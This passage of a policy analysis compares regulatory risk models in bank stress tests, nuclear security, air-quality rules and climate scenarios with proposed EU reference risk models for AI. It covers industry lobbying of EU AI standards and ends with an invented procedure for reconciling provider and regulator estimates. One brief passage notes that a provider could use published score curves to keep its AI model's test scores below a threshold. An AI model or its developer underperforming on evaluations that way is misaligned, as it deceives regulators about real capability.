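Modellers in Florida's system can check their results against claims from real storms, an advantage that AI regulators lack. Florida's private modellers are also separate companies that sell to many insurers, whereas an AI provider assesses its own product. Even so, models that have been reviewed and accepted as reasonable can give quite different loss estimates for the same area, so an insurer may be able to choose the one that supports the price it wants.

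### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

In American bank stress tests, it was the regulator that kept its models secret. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, designs a hypothetical severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. If a bank's estimated capital falls from 12% to 8% of its risk-weighted assets in that scenario, the four-point fall forms the main part of an extra capital requirement called the stress capital buffer.

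Banks complained for years that the Federal Reserve's stress tests were subjective, and sued in 2024. *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* (Schroeder, 2026) explains that the Federal Reserve long kept many of its equations and variables from them. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models and proposed a permanent process for disclosing them. In February 2026 it froze the existing buffers until 2027, when it could base new ones on models that reflected public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026).

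The Federal Reserve's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve must now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any major changes to its models. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that banking groups told a court on 3 December that they were dropping their lawsuit.

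The case for disclosure is that outsiders need to see a model to correct it. American Banker reported that Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor at the time of the proposal, argued that the stress test had never faced the rigorous scrutiny that publication would bring. Banks also have a fair claim to know how the regulator calculates a requirement that can cost them billions.

Banks could exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose it predicts that hotel loans would lose 4% of their value in a recession, but they would actually lose 8%. A bank that knows this can lend an extra $1 billion to hotels, and the test will show a loss of $40 million instead of $80 million. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade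 de teste*.

Public comments may not remove such errors, because banks have little reason to report the ones that help them. If a model starts with ten errors that overstate losses and ten that understate them, the banks will try to have the first ten corrected and may not report the rest. The model would then contain only errors in the banks' favour. A regulator that publishes its model therefore needs to pay reviewers who have no stake in the result, or at least give academics enough data to find the other errors.

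One of the new rules may make the test harder to game. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. A portfolio arranged to survive one shock may do badly in the other. The AI Office could likewise test each AI model in several versions of a scenario and use the worst result.

Another change would transfer less well to AI. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their total. Averaging is sensible when results go up and down by chance, but it would understate a risk that was growing quickly. If the estimated harm from a provider's AI models rose from €10 million to €20 million in a year, the average would be €15 million, a quarter below the latest estimate.

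Letting companies challenge a risk model without helping them game it should be easier for AI than for banking. A bank needs to see the equations that estimate its loan losses to challenge them, but it can also use them to choose which loans to make. An AI provider mainly needs to challenge assumptions such as the number of attackers, which it can't change by altering its product. The AI Office could publish those assumptions, at least for common cybercrimes, and keep the test questions private. A provider could still use the published curves that convert test scores into probabilities to work out which score to stay below, so evaluators would have to check that its AI model's scores reflected its full ability.

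## Industry influence over both kinds of model

Banks that commented on the Federal Reserve's models had little reason to point out errors that favoured them. If enough one-sided pressure of this kind succeeds, a regulator's rules can end up serving the industry it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture. Influence does not by itself amount to capture, and it can improve a risk model. For example, a company might show that a count of ransomware gangs includes the same gang twice. Correcting the count improves the model, even if the company spoke up only because the correction helps it. Influence becomes a problem when an estimate or a limit moves in the industry's favour without evidence to support the change.

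### How influence gets into a risk model

Companies can join the group that drafts a risk model, supply the data and staff it depends on, fund the people who build it, or lobby over the threshold.

| Route | Possible effect on the risk model | Innocent explanation for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting seats | The group leaves out a scenario | The scenario was implausible |
| Data and staff | The attempt rate is too low, because it counts only the misuse that companies caught | Nobody had better figures |
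| Funding | A contractor that hopes for work from AI companies picks the lower of two defensible values | The lower value had better evidence |
| Lobbying | The regulator doubles the acceptable annual harm | The old limit kept useful products off the market |

Someone who sees only the finished risk model can't tell which explanation is true. The changes can also be too small to attract attention. If a risk estimate is the product of five numbers and someone lowers each by 15%, the estimate falls by 56%, though each number may still look reasonable.

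A provider can influence its own risk model without lobbying anyone, because its staff choose the numbers and its managers want to release the product. German banks' risk estimates were lowest where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and AI companies have a similar incentive.

A reference risk model removes that direct control but gives the whole industry a single target for lobbying. Suppose halving the assumed number of attackers would save each of five companies €4 million a year. If one company halves the number in its own risk model, it saves €4 million, and a regulator can compare its figure with the other four. Halving the number in a shared risk model saves the companies €20 million in total and leaves the regulator with no other figure for comparison. Each company would benefit even if it left the lobbying to the others, which somewhat weakens its incentive to lobby,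 but five companies with a trade association can easily split the cost.

A provider with strong safeguards would want a risk model to give credit for them, while a provider that publishes its model's weights, which lets users remove the safeguards, would prefer that it didn't. These opposing interests offer some protection against bias in the estimates of uplift, but not in the estimated number of attackers, because every company benefits from a low estimate. Companies' interests are therefore most aligned on the parameters that are easiest to share, such as the number of attackers.

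### Who writes the standards

The best-documented dispute over industry seats on the bodies that shape EU AI rules is about JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI. JTC 21 currently works on high-risk systems, not systemic risk, but a committee that standardised risk models would probably have similar members.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said they were involved in the committee, or whom others described as involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

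The organisation campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, so it already had a view on the issue when it began counting. It also had to rely mostly on LinkedIn, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members. Consultants may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work there, which would inflate the corporate share. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members and the count was accurate for the members it covered, companies and consultancies could make up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on who the other 57 were.

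The same response conceded that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later the European Commission cited the committee's own survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the experts may have been categorized differently. For example, if 45% of members worked for companies, 15% were consultants and 40% were neither, industry would have 60% of the members if consultants were counted with it, but only 45% if they were counted as independents. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them.

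Headcounts also leave out much of industry's influence. National standards bodies vote, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several of them. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients. Companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and others must then argue for changes to it. An AI company with a detailed threat model would have the same advantage in a group writing a reference risk model.

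The workload also favours large organisations. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that a draft of the risk management standard drew more than 1,300 comments. Someone who studied 20 a day would need at least 65 working days. A large company can assign staff to that, but a trade union with one specialist has to choose which comments to read.

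Small firms and civil society groups still have some influence. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference to the protection of fundamental rights.

The dispute most relevant to risk modelling was over the meaning of "risk". According to an expert on the committee, large American technology companies pushed it to adopt an international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that treats risk as risk to the organisation. A company using that definition could have weighed harm to people against its own profits. The Commission found the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's requirements on quality management, and the committee wrote its own after a dispute that delayed it by more than a year. The safeguard worked here because officials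 could compare the definition with the Act. They could not catch an underestimate of the number of attackers this way, because no law sets that number.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, the campaign group took its concerns about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed rules like those that govern the Commission's own expert groups.

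The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it monitors the work closely and reviews the finished standards, but that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. It also said it held no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

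The argument about expertise is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but it isn't a reason to exempt them from disclosing those conflicts. Disclosing that an engineer works for Microsoft doesn't reduce what she knows about AI. If the Commission doesn't know who employs the experts, it can't easily tell whether seven who agree reached their views independently.

In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that important questions about transparency remained. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed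 the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions.

The decision clears the Commission of mishandling its own role, but it does not settle whether companies have too much influence in the committee, because that question was not about the Commission's conduct.

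One alternative is to take contested subjects away from the committee. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by the academics Yeung and Shaw that the Commission itself preside over politically contentious digital standards, as "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman it had no current plans to do this for AI. The change would make one public body clearly responsible, but companies would lobby that body instead.

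### Access to the drafting of the Code

Companies also had a large role in the Code of Practice. The Commission organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts to write the text, on which about 1,000 participants could comment. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports on an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group. The two groups found that AI providers, including 15 American companies, were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups. In other workshops, civil society groups, publishers and small firms could mostly just vote on questions and comments with emojis. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, adds that leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

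Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops for providers only. There was a reasonable case for holding these workshops, because providers have to carry out the Code's measures and know best which ones are workable. The Commission could have defended the extra access for that reason and published a record of each meeting.

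The evidence that companies had better access is stronger than the evidence of what they gained from it. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that providers "obtained important concessions" and that legislators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

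The list of mandatory risks got shorter. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research. Neither is among the four that every signatory must now consider. Dropping a risk from the list is like leaving a scenario out of a risk model. But the experts may have had good reasons, such as other laws against discrimination. Showing that lobbying caused the change would require connecting it to a company's request and ruling out such reasons.

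### The attackers that nuclear plants must be able to defeat

American nuclear regulation is a closer precedent, because the regulator writes a shared threat model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat" that includes the number of attackers, their weapons and the size of a vehicle bomb. Every nuclear power plant must be able to defend against that threat. The NRC publishes a general description and keeps the details secret.

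After the attacks of 11 September 2001, threat assessment staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied what terrorists had shown they could do and proposed requiring nuclear plants to defend against a stronger attack. They then asked the nuclear industry and others for comments. The industry objected to some of the changes, including the addition of certain weapons, and the staff revised some of their recommendations. The NRC approved the new requirements in April 2003.

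The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in a March 2006 report and found it generally logical and well defined. The new threat was larger than the old one, and key elements such as the number of attackers generally matched the staff's first proposal, but other important elements had changed. NRC officials told the auditors that these changes came from further analysis of intelligence, not from the industry's objections. The GAO did not show otherwise, but concluded that the way the NRC had collected comments made it appear that the agency had based changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat itself.

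The NRC's commissioners also had to decide, without explicit criteria, how much a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle. The GAO recommended that they develop such criteria, and that an office other than the threat assessment section collect the industry's comments.

The cost of defence should not affect the estimate of the threat. Suppose intelligence suggests that 200 groups could attempt a biological attack with an AI model's help, and providers say they can afford safeguards against only the 100 least capable. A regulator might accept that, but the risk model should still include all 200 groups, so that everyone can see that someone else must deal with the other 100.

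The NRC handled another difficult question more openly. Its 2007 rule on the design basis threat did not require plants to defend against attacks from the air, because the NRC considered this the job of the military and other federal agencies. Critics disagreed with the decision, but they could see what the NRC had left out and why.

The GAO could assess the secret parts of the threat because its staff had access to them. Anyone who checks a reference risk model for biological attacks would need similar access, because no one could tell from the public version whether a change was justified.

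### Contractors with several roles

Some organisations that build risk models for governments also have ties to AI companies or campaign for particular policies. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and the documented ties do not all favour the same interests.

SecureBio, which works for both the AI Office and CAISI, also has ties to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results from its biological evaluations in their system cards. An organisation in that position could lose useful access if it upset the companies. SecureBio also knows more about testing AI models for biological risks than almost anyone else, partly because it has worked with these companies.

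SaferAI, another of the AI Office's contractors, has a different interest. It also grades AI companies and campaigns for quantitative risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues, whose team includes SaferAI staff, call for institutions that can maintain risk models over time. They may well be right, but such institutions would also need to hire people like them. Given these commitments, SaferAI is unlikely to be lenient with AI companies. It is more likely to favour its own method or give too little weight to evidence that a risk is small.

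If the consultancy Technopolis found a gap in the Code while modelling sociotechnical risks, it would be pointing to a weakness in a process it had supported. GovAI, which is helping with threat modelling, publishes recommendations on how the EU should regulate the same risks. None of these ties shows that anyone has biased an estimate.

Euronews (2025) reports that the AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to help draft the Code. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, alleged that the consultancies had conflicts of interest, and the groups prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said that the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism. Four civil society organisations have since alleged a conflict of interest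 in the appointment of the Commission's Special Envoy for Industrial AI, a case recorded in the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026).

The AI Office could deal with much of this by making every contractor publish a list of its recent clients and funders, and those of its subcontractors. Readers could then judge these ties for themselves, and the AI Office could keep a contractor out of decisions about its own clients while still using its expertise on other work.

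### Safeguards that would help

The easiest safeguard to adopt is a public log of changes. For each one, the AI Office would record the old and new values, the evidence for the change and who requested it. Such a log would have made the dispute about the NRC much easier to settle, although an auditor with clearance would have had to read the secret entries.

A log can also reveal patterns across entries. Suppose a regulator makes 20 changes after comments from companies, and 18 of them lower the estimated risk. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, the chance of at least 18 reductions would be about 1 in 5,000. The regulator would then have reason to look harder for errors that understate the risk, although the pattern would not prove that any of the 18 changes was wrong.

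Separating the people who build a risk model from those who check it prevents a more obvious conflict. In 2004 the American nuclear industry's trade association hired a security firm, Wackenhut, to supply the mock attackers who test plants' defences, even though Wackenhut also guarded about half the plants. The GAO pointed out the potential conflict, and in 2005 Congress told the NRC to mitigate such conflicts. The European Commission avoided a similar problem with AI standards. It had previously used the consultancy EY, which has industry clients and staff on JTC 21, to assess draft standards. According to the Corporate Europe Observatory investigation, the Commission confirmed that it would not use EY for AI.

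Separation is harder for AI risk models because few people could do either job. If the AI Office barred everyone who had worked with a company, a contractor or another government, it might have no qualified auditors left. It could instead ask the team responsible for cyber risks to check the structure and calculations of the biological risk model, and ask biologists from outside the AI field to check the rest.

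Evaluators have a reason to please whoever chooses and pays them. A two-year experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

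The AI Office could likewise collect fees from providers and assign evaluators itself. Random assignment would help less in AI, because there might be only three qualified evaluators for a biological test and a provider could build relationships with all of them. The independent checks would also be harder, since an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but can't measure the true probability of a pandemic. The checks would have to focus on test scores, which a second evaluator can reproduce.

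Funding public-interest groups helps only if the money pays for enough expertise. The European Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the group that represents consumers in European standardisation, €833,000 to the environmental group and €366,000 to the trade union confederation. These sums cover all standards, not only those for AI. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, the trade union confederation could afford two and a little extra help. The groups also have no vote on the final text.

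Public funders can also withdraw their money. According to the European Environmental Bureau's *No evidence of a scandal* (2026), a group of members of the European Parliament recommended in November 2026 that the EU restrict its funding of civil society. The Bureau, an environmental organisation, has an interest in the outcome. For a reference risk model, a fixed budget for several years would protect the public-interest experts better than an annual grant. They would also need access to the working risk model to test the numbers instead of just commenting on a summary.

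Recording dissent would protect anyone in the minority, whoever they worked for. If most members of a group think there are 100 attempts a year and one has good evidence for 1,000, the published risk model could include both values and the reasons for them. If an AI model stayed within the limit only at the lower value, the AI Office would have to explain publicly why it had chosen that value. Companies could abuse this rule by disputing every number they disliked, so a dissenting member should have to supply an alternative value and evidence for it.

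## Combining a reference model with provider models

A reference risk model can contain mistakes even if no company has influenced it, and everyone who relies on it will then make the same mistakes at the same time. This is the main technical objection to a single shared risk model. Central banks had this problem in 2025 with their shared climate scenarios.

### The retracted paper behind the climate scenarios

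The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and financial supervisors that had 152 members in January 2026, according to its *From Principles to Practice* (2026). It publishes scenarios of how climate change and climate policy could affect the economy. According to IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose staff help build the scenarios, central banks require commercial banks to use them in climate stress tests.

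The scenarios depend on a "damage function", a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output. The network's earlier function used only average temperatures. For the fifth edition, in November 2024, the network switched to a function by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), whose paper *Nature* had published that April. The new function also covered rainfall and swings in temperature, and allowed a climate shock to hold back the economy for up to ten years.

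The switch raised the estimated loss of global output in 2050, compared with a world without climate change, from 2–5% in the previous edition to 7–15%, depending on the scenario (NGFS, 2024). Most of the increase came from the assumption that climate shocks have lasting effects.

On 6 August 2025, *Nature* published a critique that traced much of the paper's result to data for one country, Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the data for 1995 to 1999 rested on the wrong kind of exchange rate and later figures came from a different source, so the country's economy appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000. In a second critique a week later, Christof Schötz, a researcher in Munich and at PIK itself, argued that the paper had understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as independent evidence when their economies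 move together.

The three researchers corrected the data and changed their method. Their central estimate of the income lost by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction. The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and plan to submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

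A sound new function might also have raised the network's figures, so the jump in them does not measure the error. Experts still disagree about how large the error was. According to the researchers' own correction, the paper overstated mid-century losses by less than a tenth. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the first group of critics thought the paper's estimated loss for 2100, 62% of global output, was about three times earlier estimates. It also reports that leaving out Uzbekistan brought the figure close to those estimates. Schötz told the site that the correction had not resolved his objections either.

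The network warned its users quickly but has been slow to replace the numbers. In August 2025 it added a notice to the web page for the NGFS (2024) scenarios, describing the effect of the researchers' revisions as limited. On the day of the retraction, the network told users to bear it in mind, promised an updated method by the end of 2026 and announced an independent scientific advisory committee, but it gave no replacement figures (NGFS, 2025). The sixth edition was not on the NGFS list of publications on 19 October 2026. If it appears on schedule, banks will have had the disputed numbers for about two years, including nearly 17 months after the first critique. The network's strategy leaves any changes to the wider long-term modelling framework until the seventh edition. Carbon Tracker, a think tank, points out that the network's size and consensus decision-making limit how fast it can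 adopt new research.

Large users could protect themselves by redoing the analysis. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, closely followed the network's approach while trying to fix the known data problems, and found smaller but still negative effects on share prices. A small bank is unlikely to have staff who could do this. The network's disclaimer makes users responsible for their own risk management, but that does little to protect users who can't check a damage function.

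### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

The network's scenarios already came from more than one model, but this did not protect them from a problem in a shared input. REMIND-MAgPIE simulates the energy system, land use and the economy, while NiGEM simulates national economies and their financial markets. A footnote to the NGFS (2025) statement lists results from both as affected, because both used the same damage function. That function came from a single paper, so agreement between the two models was not independent confirmation.

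A simple formula shows how much several models are worth when their errors are related. If the models are equally accurate and someone averages their results, then:

*equivalent number of independent models = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here n is the number of models and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Ten models with unrelated errors count as ten independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two. Schötz's objection to the climate paper uses the same reasoning, with regions in place of models.

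Using different data in a second model protects against data errors, but catching a mistaken assumption requires a different assumption. *Climate economics isn't broken*, from the EDHEC Climate Institute at a French business school, reports that the institute's own damage estimates, which don't use the faulty Uzbek data, agree with the retracted ones in direction and order of magnitude. This is good evidence that the damage is real, but it doesn't settle whether the loss is nearer 5% or 15%, which matters a great deal to a bank. The paper also describes a critique by the analyst Hopper, published on the website of the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby. He argues that the function exaggerates losses by adding up the delayed effects of each shock without letting them fade. If this is a mistake, a second team making the same assumption about delays would have repeated it even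 with perfect data.

AI risk models could easily share errors. A provider and the AI Office might each build a model of ransomware, with different structures and staff, yet take the number of gangs from the same security firm and estimate the effect of AI from the same benchmark. The field is small enough that they might also interview the same experts. To find such overlaps, both should list the source of every parameter. The AI Office could then pay for a second estimate, from different evidence, of the few parameters that are both uncertain and influential. This would cost much less than a complete second model.

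According to Jackson and colleagues, participants in their workshop were moving towards agreement that AI needs several risk models rather than one. One reason was that different decisions call for different structures. A risk model for judging whether a threshold has been crossed has to be clear about where that threshold lies, while one for choosing safeguards has to represent the steps where a safeguard could work. The other reason was that disagreement between models reveals which assumptions matter most.

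Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from weather forecasting, Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Suppose one risk model predicts 20 ransomware attacks of a certain kind in a year, another predicts 40, and the two start with equal weights. If 38 independent attacks occur that year, the second model's weight rises above 99%. Models have almost no track record of predicting catastrophes, so for these the average would mostly reflect the weights someone chose at the start. A regulator should therefore publish each model's results as well.

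### Who builds and who checks

Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with preset thresholds to decide whether to certify the AI model for deployment. The EU could adopt the modelling and audits without much difficulty, but certification would need new legislation because the AI Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to get approval before release.

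This arrangement uses the provider's knowledge without letting the provider choose the threshold. Its weakness is that it relies on only one risk model, the provider's. An auditor can check whether the provider's evidence supports its numbers, but will find it harder to notice a missing scenario or a consistent bias towards low values, as German bank supervisors did. An auditor with a reference risk model could at least compare the two models.

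Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they examined, from nuclear power to submarines, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. An AI regulator might, for example, forbid the release of any AI model that can complete a certain set of pathogen-design tasks, whatever its estimated risk. This rule would still protect the public if the reference risk model's estimate of the number of attackers were wrong by a factor of ten. It would not be the kind of guarantee an engineer can give for a reactor, because nobody can yet prove from an AI model's design what it will never do.

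Some of the workshop's participants wanted providers to build at least the baseline risk models, which outside evaluators would then validate, challenge or extend using their own information. With only the provider's data, evaluators could correct its reasoning but not its facts. Participants also thought that an organisation that helps a company with its risk model should not later audit it. They cited insurers, product-testing laboratories and standards agencies as bodies that combine expertise with consistent methods, but considered none a perfect fit.

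The participants discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the results of many independent climate models rather than running a single official one. An AI version could take risk models from providers, governments and universities and explain where they agree. It would avoid the problem of a single shared model as long as the models it assessed had different sources.

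Jackson and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the IPCC. Its reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of the models. Suppose five risk models put the annual harm from an AI-enabled attack at €1 million, €2 million, €4 million, €8 million and €50 million. If every member of a similar body for AI had to approve its summary, the government of a country with a large AI company could refuse to sign until the highest figure was moved to a footnote. A smaller expert body could work faster and resist such pressure more easily, but governments and companies might be less willing to trust it or give it data.

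Independent researchers could also contribute without any formal role. Jan and Charbel (2025), in a post on the forum LessWrong, encourage them to publish risk models. They argue that because the Code requires providers to use state-of-the-art methods and consider public information, companies should in theory have to use work that improves the state of the art. This probably overstates the Code's effect, since providers need only take such material into account. But independent publication is a cheap way to get models that neither a provider nor the AI Office controls. Jan and Charbel found fewer than ten papers that model catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, so a few good ones could have a lot of influence.

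### Two risk models for every nuclear plant

American nuclear regulation has had both kinds of risk model for decades. Every operating nuclear plant has a detailed model that its operator maintains, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a second model of each plant. The Idaho National Laboratory maintains the NRC's models, which are called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models.

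Both kinds build on methods from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. An event tree starts with a problem, such as the loss of outside electricity, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could have caused it. Together they give the annual chance of damage to the reactor's core.

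The SPAR models follow common conventions and rely largely on average failure rates for the whole industry. An operator's model usually has more detail about its own plant. When inspectors find a significant fault, NRC analysts use the SPAR model to estimate how much it raised the annual chance of core damage. The result falls into one of four colour bands:

| Increase in the annual chance of core damage | Colour |
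|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Green |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Red |

A more serious colour brings more inspections. Before the NRC decides the colour, the operator can present its own analysis. Suppose a backup pump was out of order for three months. The NRC's model gives an increase of 1 in 50,000, which is yellow. The operator's model gives 1 in 200,000, which is white, because it assumes that workers could have connected a portable pump. The two sides can then argue about whether the workers had enough time, equipment and training to do that. The operator's knowledge can change the result, but the NRC makes the final decision.

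The NRC is much better placed than the AI Office to maintain a second model. Its inspectors work at the plants every day, and the industry has decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Plant designs also change slowly, while AI providers may replace their products often. The two nuclear models are often not fully independent, though, because they start from the same industry-wide failure rates. Comparing them is therefore more likely to reveal a disagreement about one plant than an error in the shared data.

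### Preferred models for air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes a different approach and has companies run the regulator's model themselves. A company that wants to build a large new source of pollution generally has to show that it won't cause or contribute to a breach of air-quality standards. The EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models*, which is part of federal regulations, lists the preferred models for doing this, including AERMOD for most pollution within 50 kilometres of its source. The company enters its emissions, the height of its chimneys, the local weather and the terrain, and AERMOD calculates how polluted the nearby air would be.

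A company can use an alternative if it meets one of three conditions:

- The alternative gives equivalent results, meaning within 2% of the preferred model's.
- It performs better than the preferred model in a statistical comparison with measured air quality for the same kind of case.
- The EPA has no preferred model for the case, or the preferred one is less suitable. The company must then show, among other things, that the alternative has had scientific peer review, that suitable data exist to run it, and that tests have not found it biased towards underestimates.

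An EPA regional office decides whether a company may use a different model, and it needs the agreement of the Model Clearinghouse, a central group set up to keep decisions consistent across the country. A company therefore can't switch models just because another one gives a lower number.

For AI, the second condition could work only for common cybercrimes, where a provider might show that its estimate of the number of attempts matched recorded attacks better than the default did. The third condition's requirement to rule out a bias towards underestimates would suit AI well. A provider could meet it in part by showing that its earlier predictions had not usually been too low, for example its predictions of how often its safeguards would fail.

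The air-quality system also shows that replacing a preferred model can take many years. The committee that developed AERMOD began work in 1991, and the EPA adopted the model in 2005. The physics of smoke didn't change in that time, so the delay mostly meant using a somewhat less accurate model for longer. AI systems would change greatly over 14 years, so a reference model that took as long to replace would be badly out of date.

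### A combined procedure for AI

The AI Office could combine features of both American systems. Providers would run a common set of defaults, as companies run AERMOD, and would also keep their own risk models, as nuclear operators do. The procedure below is an illustration, and the AI Office has not proposed it. It uses the scenario from the beginning, in which criminal gangs extort hospitals. The scenario, the provider and the limit of €10 million on the harm that the provider's AI model may add each year are all invented.

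**1. The AI Office publishes scenarios and defaults.** For each scenario, it lists the steps, a default value and range for every parameter, and the source of each value. The hospital scenario without AI uses the figures given earlier as defaults, including 200 attempts a year, and has an expected harm of €12 million. The AI Office also publishes curves that convert test scores into parameter values for scenarios with AI. For biological attacks, it would give the sensitive values only to people with clearance, under the kind of tiered disclosure described earlier.

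Seeing the defaults can influence providers' own estimates. If the AI Office publishes a default of 200 attempts, a provider that would have guessed 600 may settle on 250, which makes the comparison less informative. For each new scenario, the AI Office should therefore collect the providers' estimates before it publishes the defaults. SaferAI's experts similarly made their first estimates alone.

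**2. Each provider runs the defaults and its own risk model.** On the default curves, the provider's test scores correspond to 300 attempts a year and a 30% chance of getting into the network, so the AI model adds €15 million, as before. The provider's own risk model assumes only 240 attempts, because its safeguards turn many gangs away, and a 25% chance of getting in, so the AI model adds €6 million. But the provider has also found a scenario that the AI Office missed, in which gangs use the provider's AI agents to attack a software supplier that serves many hospitals. This adds €1 million, for a total of €7 million.

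**3. The provider gives evidence for each departure.** A reviewer can change one value at a time to see how much depends on it:

| Values used | Attempts per year | Chance of getting in | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defaults | 300 | 30% | €15 million |
| Provider's attempts only | 240 | 30% | €9.6 million |
| Provider's chance only | 300 | 25% | €10.5 million |
| Both of the provider's values | 240 | 25% | €6 million |

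The provider uses records of blocked accounts to support the lower number of attempts, and tests on two imitation hospital networks to support the lower chance of getting in. The default applies until a reviewer accepts the evidence. A provider that wants to raise a value or add a scenario shouldn't have to prove anything first, because it has little reason to exaggerate its own risk.

**4. Reviewers examine large gaps.** The AI Office could order a review whenever the two totals differ by more than a factor of two or fall on opposite sides of the limit. Both are true here. The reviewers accept the records of blocked accounts but decide that two imitation networks are too few, so they use the default chance of 30%. The hospital scenario then adds €9.6 million, and the supplier scenario brings the total to €10.6 million. The provider has to strengthen its safeguards. Neither starting calculation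 would have produced this total, because the default calculation excluded safeguards and the supplier, while the provider was too optimistic about hospitals' defences.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of reports that show no gap, because a provider that agrees with every default may have done careful work or may have copied the defaults.

The workload looks manageable for one type of risk. Suppose five providers each release two major AI models a year and assess each one against nine scenarios, which makes 90 comparisons a year. If a quarter of them need a review, and each review takes two people two weeks, the total is about 90 person-weeks of work a year, or two full-time staff. Investigating a provider that refused to cooperate would take much longer.

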